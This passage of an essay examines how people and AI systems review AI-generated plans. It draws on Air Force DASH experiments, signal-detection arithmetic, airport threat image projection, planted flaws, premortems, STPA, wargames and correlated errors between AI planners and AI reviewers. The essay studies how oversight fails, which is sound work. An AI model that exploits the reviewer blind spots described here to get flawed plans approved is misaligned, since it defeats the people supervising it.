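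More powerful editing tools did not lead to better plans. Participants reached the right final answer in 71% of tasks with basic tools and in 64% with tools that could also merge steps, split them or rewrite part of a plan. With so few participants, that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is checking changes and fitting them into the rest of the plan.

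### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has compared AI planners with human ones in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH-2, in 2025, AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds. Militarnyi reported that some of them used the wrong sensors, an error a reviewer can catch only by knowing both the weather forecast and what each sensor can do.

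At that speed, review takes most of the time. An officer who spends five minutes on each of the ten options needs 50 minutes, 375 times as long as the software took to write them. The obvious way for commanders to keep the speed advantage is to review fewer options or spend less time on each.

In DASH-3, 97% of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's plans. A plan counted as viable if it could work, so the invented campaign could count as viable even if it started a nuclear war.

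The published results also don't report how many bad plans the reviewers caught or how many good ones they rejected. Without those figures, the experiments are evidence of how well the software plans, but not of how well officers would supervise it.

### How better planners change the reviewer's job

As planners improve, reviewers have fewer flaws to find. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* reports a test with 200 questions in which three successively stronger models produced 51, 28 and 5 faulty plans. A reviewer who checked ten plans a day would see two or three faulty ones a day from the weakest model, but only one every four days from the strongest.

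A similar calculation with the DASH-3 figures gives 520 non-viable plans in 1,000 at the human rate and 30 at the best system's rate. Suppose a reviewer tells viable plans from non-viable ones with an illustrative d′ of 2. In the first two columns below, the reviewer's criterion is midway between the averages for viable and non-viable plans. In the last, the reviewer demands more evidence before objecting, which minimises total errors when only 30 in 1,000 plans are non-viable.

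| Per 1,000 plans | 48% viable | 97% viable, same criterion | 97% viable, more evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-viable plans stopped | 437 | 25 | 7 |
| Non-viable plans approved | 83 | 5 | 23 |
| Viable plans stopped | 76 | 154 | 3 |
| Objections that are correct | 85% | 14% | 70% |

The better planner is a clear improvement in either case, because far fewer non-viable plans get through. But if the reviewer keeps the same criterion, about six in seven of their objections will now be false alarms. If complaints about these lead the reviewer to object less, they will miss 77% of the non-viable plans instead of 16%.

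In the experiments on AI-generated plans by Ghosh and colleagues, He and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, about 40% to 60% of the plans were flawed, so the experiments did not test reviewers on plans that are rarely flawed. If the low-prevalence effect applies to plans, people would miss a larger share of flaws when only 3% of plans have one.

A better planner can also make the reviewer less likely to stop a catastrophic plan by accident. Suppose a few plans contain a catastrophic flaw that the reviewer cannot recognise, and that these plans are as likely to be viable as any others. The reviewer will then stop a catastrophic plan only by objecting to something else. The chance of this equals the share of all plans that the reviewer stops, which is 51% in the first column of the table, 18% in the second and 1% in the third.

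The better planner might produce fewer catastrophic plans, but a viability score cannot show whether it does. If rejected plans were never resubmitted, a planner that moved the reviewer from the first column to the third would have to produce about half as many catastrophic plans for the reviewer to approve the same number of them.

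## Which methods of review find more flaws

If better planners leave fewer but harder-to-find flaws, the way a remedy changes the review matters a great deal. Breaks and planted test items mainly keep reviewers looking and make them more willing to object. Assigned viewpoints, hazard analysis and wargames can help reviewers recognise a danger they would otherwise miss.

### Breaks and fake weapons

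Short breaks are the easiest remedy for reviewer fatigue. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes a European airport where screeners changed positions about every 20 minutes so that nobody watched X-rays for long. A plan reviewer can get much the same benefit by stopping for a few minutes between plans. Breaks may help a tired reader catch local errors, but they can't make up for missing knowledge, such as an officer not knowing that the radar in step 9 warns of nuclear missiles.

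Airports also try to keep screeners looking by projecting prerecorded images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, a technique called *threat image projection*. These fakes usually appear in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a weapon and presses a button, a message immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff check the bag further. A message also appears when a screener misses a fake, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

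Fake images of prohibited items work fairly well as a test of security screeners. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners over four years, and compared the results with covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the real items. A screener whose score on the fake images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test.

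It is less clear that the fakes make screeners better at catching real weapons, because the study had no comparison group that worked without the fakes. Screeners caught more fakes over the years, but may have learned to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures of only about 250 objects, and the airport replaced as few as 10% of the pictures a year.

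The experiment with newly trained screeners gives some support, since part of their improvement on a set full of banned objects carried over to the next set. But the airport's fakes appeared in only 2.9% of bags, and Wolfe's volunteers showed the low-prevalence effect even when 10% of images contained a target, so inserting fakes at the airport's rate would probably weaken the effect but not remove it. It could also backfire, because screeners who only ever see fake weapons may assume a bag is safe once the message says that no fake is present.

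### Planting flaws in plans

A headquarters could add fake plans with known flaws to an officer's review queue and reveal each fake as soon as the officer had approved or rejected it. This would give reviewers the quick feedback they normally lack. If 3% of plans were fakes, reading them would take about 3% of the officer's time, though writing convincing ones would take much longer. Someone would also have to make sure that an approved fake never became a real order.

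Measuring one person's skill with planted flaws would be slow. Buser and colleagues found that a screener had to see about 100 fakes before the score was reliable enough to give a first indication of ability. An officer who reviews ten plans a day, 3% of them with planted flaws, would need 333 working days to see that many. Twenty officers together would need 17 days, so the method is better suited to measuring a headquarters than an individual.

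Planting can also help estimate how many real flaws reviewers have missed. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed this for software in the 1970s:

estimated real flaws = real flaws found × flaws planted / planted flaws found

Suppose the staff plant ten flaws, and reviewers find five of them along with four real ones. The formula gives eight real flaws, so four probably remain. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If the staff plant only unsuitable sensors and reviewers catch them all, the formula will give zero remaining flaws, even in the invented campaign.

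People can only plant flaws they have already imagined. Players of the phone game searched for common contraband over millions of trials and were still poor at finding the rarest items. Practice on missing tankers might likewise teach officers to look for missing tankers and little else. Practice on planted flaws in how steps interact might build a more general habit of comparing steps. An experimenter could test this by training one group on conflicts over fuel and airspace, then measuring whether it finds more conflicts of a kind it never practised, such as an evacuation that depends on an alarm someone has switched off.

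### Reading from an assigned viewpoint

Software engineers have tested several ways to guide a reader through a long document. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) distinguishes *ad hoc reading*, in which people follow their own experience, from *checklist-based reading*, in which everyone works through the same list. In *perspective-based reading*, each person takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document.

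Each reviewer is given a task along with a viewpoint. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) gives the example of a reader who acts as a tester and works out how to test each item in a list of software requirements. If a requirement is only that a page should load "quickly", the tester cannot write a test and so notices the gap.

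For the invented campaign, one reader could act as a tanker crew and calculate the fuel left after every step. Another could act as the opponent's air defence commander and write down what the commander would see each hour. A dead radar, a silent satellite and approaching submarines would appear close together in that reader's notes, although they are pages apart in the plan. That reader would still have to know what the radar and the satellite do for the opponent.

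In a 1995 experiment by Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili, 48 graduate students inspected software requirements in teams of three. Teams whose members each had instructions for finding a particular class of fault detected roughly 35% more faults than teams that used a checklist or no method. The instructions helped reviewers find the targeted faults without making them worse at finding others. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several experiments in which reviewing from particular viewpoints worked better than using checklists, including one with professional developers in 1996 and its two replications.

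Reading from an assigned viewpoint does not always find more defects than using a checklist. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) cites an experiment on design documents in which checklist readers found 70% of the defects and viewpoint readers found 69%, although the checklist took longer. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, who had identified the problem of errors spread across a program, compared three methods of reading object-oriented code. The checklist did best, and they recommended combining it with another method.

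Checklists have often done no better than ad hoc reading. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* reports one experiment with this result. These studies suggest that reading from a particular viewpoint often helps, but the benefit depends on the document and on how well the instructions fit its faults.

Reviewers who read a plan from different viewpoints can find interaction flaws that affect one person or organisation, and some downstream harm. Each viewpoint requires a full reading. If a plan takes two hours to read, four viewpoints take eight hours of work, although four people can finish in one afternoon.

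### Imagining that the plan has already failed

In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. After everyone has learned the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the planners use the list to strengthen the plan.

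One of Klein's examples is a project to give military air-campaign planners better algorithms. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent through a long earlier meeting said that one algorithm wouldn't run properly on the laptops used in the field, so users would wait hours for results. The developers then revealed a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. This was an interaction flaw, because the algorithm and the laptop were each fine alone, and the team already knew enough to find and fix it.

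The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but that study measured the explanations people gave, not whether they were correct. It also found that people's explanations depended on whether they treated the outcome as certain, and hardly at all on whether they placed it in the past.

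In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. People who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than people who criticised it in other ways, such as listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if planners are overconfident, but it is not the same as finding flaws. The experiment did not compare a sound plan with a flawed one, so the premortem may have made people more suspicious of any plan (a change of criterion, in signal detection terms) without making them better at telling flawed plans from sound ones (sensitivity).

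A premortem can turn up any flaw that someone in the room can imagine. It probably helps most when people are keeping doubts to themselves, because it makes raising them part of the job. A team can finish one within an hour. But if everyone believes that the radar only tracks satellites, the team will only list other problems.

### Working backwards from the harm

Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, *STPA* (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts from the disasters that people want to prevent. It has four steps:

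1. List the losses to avoid and the situations that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands they give and the information they receive.
3. For each command, work out when it would be dangerous.
4. Explain how each dangerous command could come about, including through a controller's false belief.

Step 3 considers four possibilities. For the command that shut off Mars Polar Lander's engines, they would look like this:

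| How a command can be dangerous | Engine shut-off |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The engines keep firing on the ground, and the lander may tip over |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The engines stop while the lander is still in the air |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It comes more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown, and the lander may tip over |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single shut-off command |

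An analyst would next consider why the software might shut off the engines in mid-air. One reason is that it wrongly registers a touchdown. The analyst would then look at the leg sensors and at anything that could trigger them early. Because the search starts from the harm, the analyst doesn't have to try every combination of parts.

The method is practical for long plans. A 40-step plan with one command per step has 160 possibilities to consider, four for each command. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 13 hours, while spending one minute on every group of three steps would take four working weeks. Explaining how the dangerous commands could arise takes more time, and analyzing a large system can take months.

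For the invented campaign, the analyst could include the opponent's nuclear commanders as controllers. One dangerous command they could give is to prepare a launch when no nuclear attack is coming. The analyst would then list what might make the commanders believe in an attack, which could lead the analyst to consider steps 9, 17 and 31 together. The analyst would miss this if they left the opponent out of the diagram or didn't know what the radar was for.

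Most of the evidence in favour of STPA comes from people who developed or promote it. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, reports that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, in less time. The older methods include *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which engineers take each component, work out how it could fail and trace the consequences. According to the handbook, only STPA found the causes of some real accidents that the analysts had not heard about.

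Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues found a smaller advantage for STPA in a 2019 comparison on a collision avoidance system for cars. STPA found more software hazards and slightly more hazards from interactions between components, while FMEA found more component failures. Both methods found almost all the types of hazard. This was a single case study, and counting hazards gives a trivial one the same weight as a catastrophic one. Still, the results fit what each method is designed to look for, which gives reviewers a reason to use both if they want to find local errors and interaction flaws.

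People can also answer STPA's questions incorrectly. The experts who reviewed the Mars landing asked about a premature touchdown signal but accepted a reassuring answer.

### Playing the opponent

In a wargame, people act out the two sides of a conflict and respond to each other's moves. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether this predicts real decisions better than thinking about the opponent's position. They used disguised descriptions of nine real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over water. Participants had to predict which of several decisions the people involved had made. Green and Armstrong reported these results in 2011:

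| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Naval postgraduate students thinking about each side's role | 31% |
| Undergraduates thinking about each side's role | 33% |
| Novices acting out the roles in groups | 60% |

This is some of the best evidence that a method can help people foresee downstream harm. It suggests that telling an officer to imagine being the opponent helps very little, while having two groups play out the campaign could help a lot. But a 60% success rate is far from reliable, and none of the nine conflicts was a nuclear crisis.

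A wargame can also expose a mistake in a whole strategy. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game, the American side used limited nuclear strikes to try to make the Soviet Union stop fighting. According to *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), by political scientist Paul Bracken, the Soviet team did not back down, and the game ended in a full nuclear exchange with half a billion dead. Nobody can know whether the real Soviet leadership would have done the same.

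One war game shows only one way that events could go. If the opponent has a 10% chance of responding with a nuclear alert, a staff would have to play 22 independent games for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. A small role-play can take an afternoon, but Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, took about two years to prepare and cost $250 million.

The organisers of that exercise also showed how people can override an unwelcome result. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the opposing side, sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and then restricted what Van Riper's side could do. They needed a fleet to test other things, but a commander who wanted to know whether the plan was safe would have needed the original result.

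Computer simulations can run thousands of times overnight, which makes them good for checking fuel, timing and traffic, but they contain only what someone put into them. If the staff mistakenly enter the radar as a satellite tracker, its loss will appear harmless in every run.

### What AI reviewers can check

AI systems can already find mistakes that experts have missed in technical work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers initially thought it had made several more errors, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. The corrected solutions matched Astra's answers.

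Astra found the experts' mistakes by solving the problems from scratch rather than by reading their solutions. People then investigated why the answers differed. The same approach would suit the parts of a plan that have a definite answer. An AI could recalculate every route and fuel load, and an officer could examine only the disagreements. This could catch local errors and interaction flaws such as an overloaded generator. Chandra and colleagues allowed eight hours for most problems, so the computer time could delay an urgent plan. Much of the human effort would go into investigating false alarms.

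Judging a proposal's overall quality is a different task from finding its flaws. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

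The human figure is somewhat inflated because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague and rated one at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of the researchers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of people who have discussed the proposals. A commenter there estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

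Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions but, judging by its overall score, on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. An AI plan reviewer with this bias might favour the campaign that best carries out the general's order, even if the order is a bad idea.

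The *TASTE* labels also record which proposal people liked, so they don't show which one would have worked. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to plan review because it tests whether models can judge the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals before anyone carries them out, but its labels also come from human reviewers' opinions. To show that AI can recognise a catastrophic plan, researchers would have to test it on plans whose outcomes are known.

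### When planner and reviewer share a blind spot

A second AI is a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes. In one of the physics problems, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model GLM both took formulas from a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime and used them unchanged in four dimensions. Without internet access, these two models and a third, DeepSeek, all calculated lengths where the problem required areas. Different companies built the three models, so using a reviewer from another company would not have been enough.

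In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined hundreds of language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

People who work independently can also make errors that coincide. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. The researchers ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

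Shared blind spots also make an AI reviewer look better in trials than it will be in use. Suppose an AI planner's drafts contain 100 flaws, and it fixes 90 of them before submitting them for review. A copy of the same AI might catch 90% of the flaws that people plant in a trial, but few or none of the ten that remain in the drafts, because it tends to miss the same flaws as the planner. A weaker reviewer that catches half of all flaws, including half of those the planner misses, would find five of the ten.

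Giving a reviewer different information can help more than using a different model. An AI reviewer that works from the same database as the staff will repeat their mistake of treating the radar in step 9 as a satellite tracker. Separate sources on the opponent's warning system, or an officer who has studied it, would be more useful than a more capable model that uses the same records.
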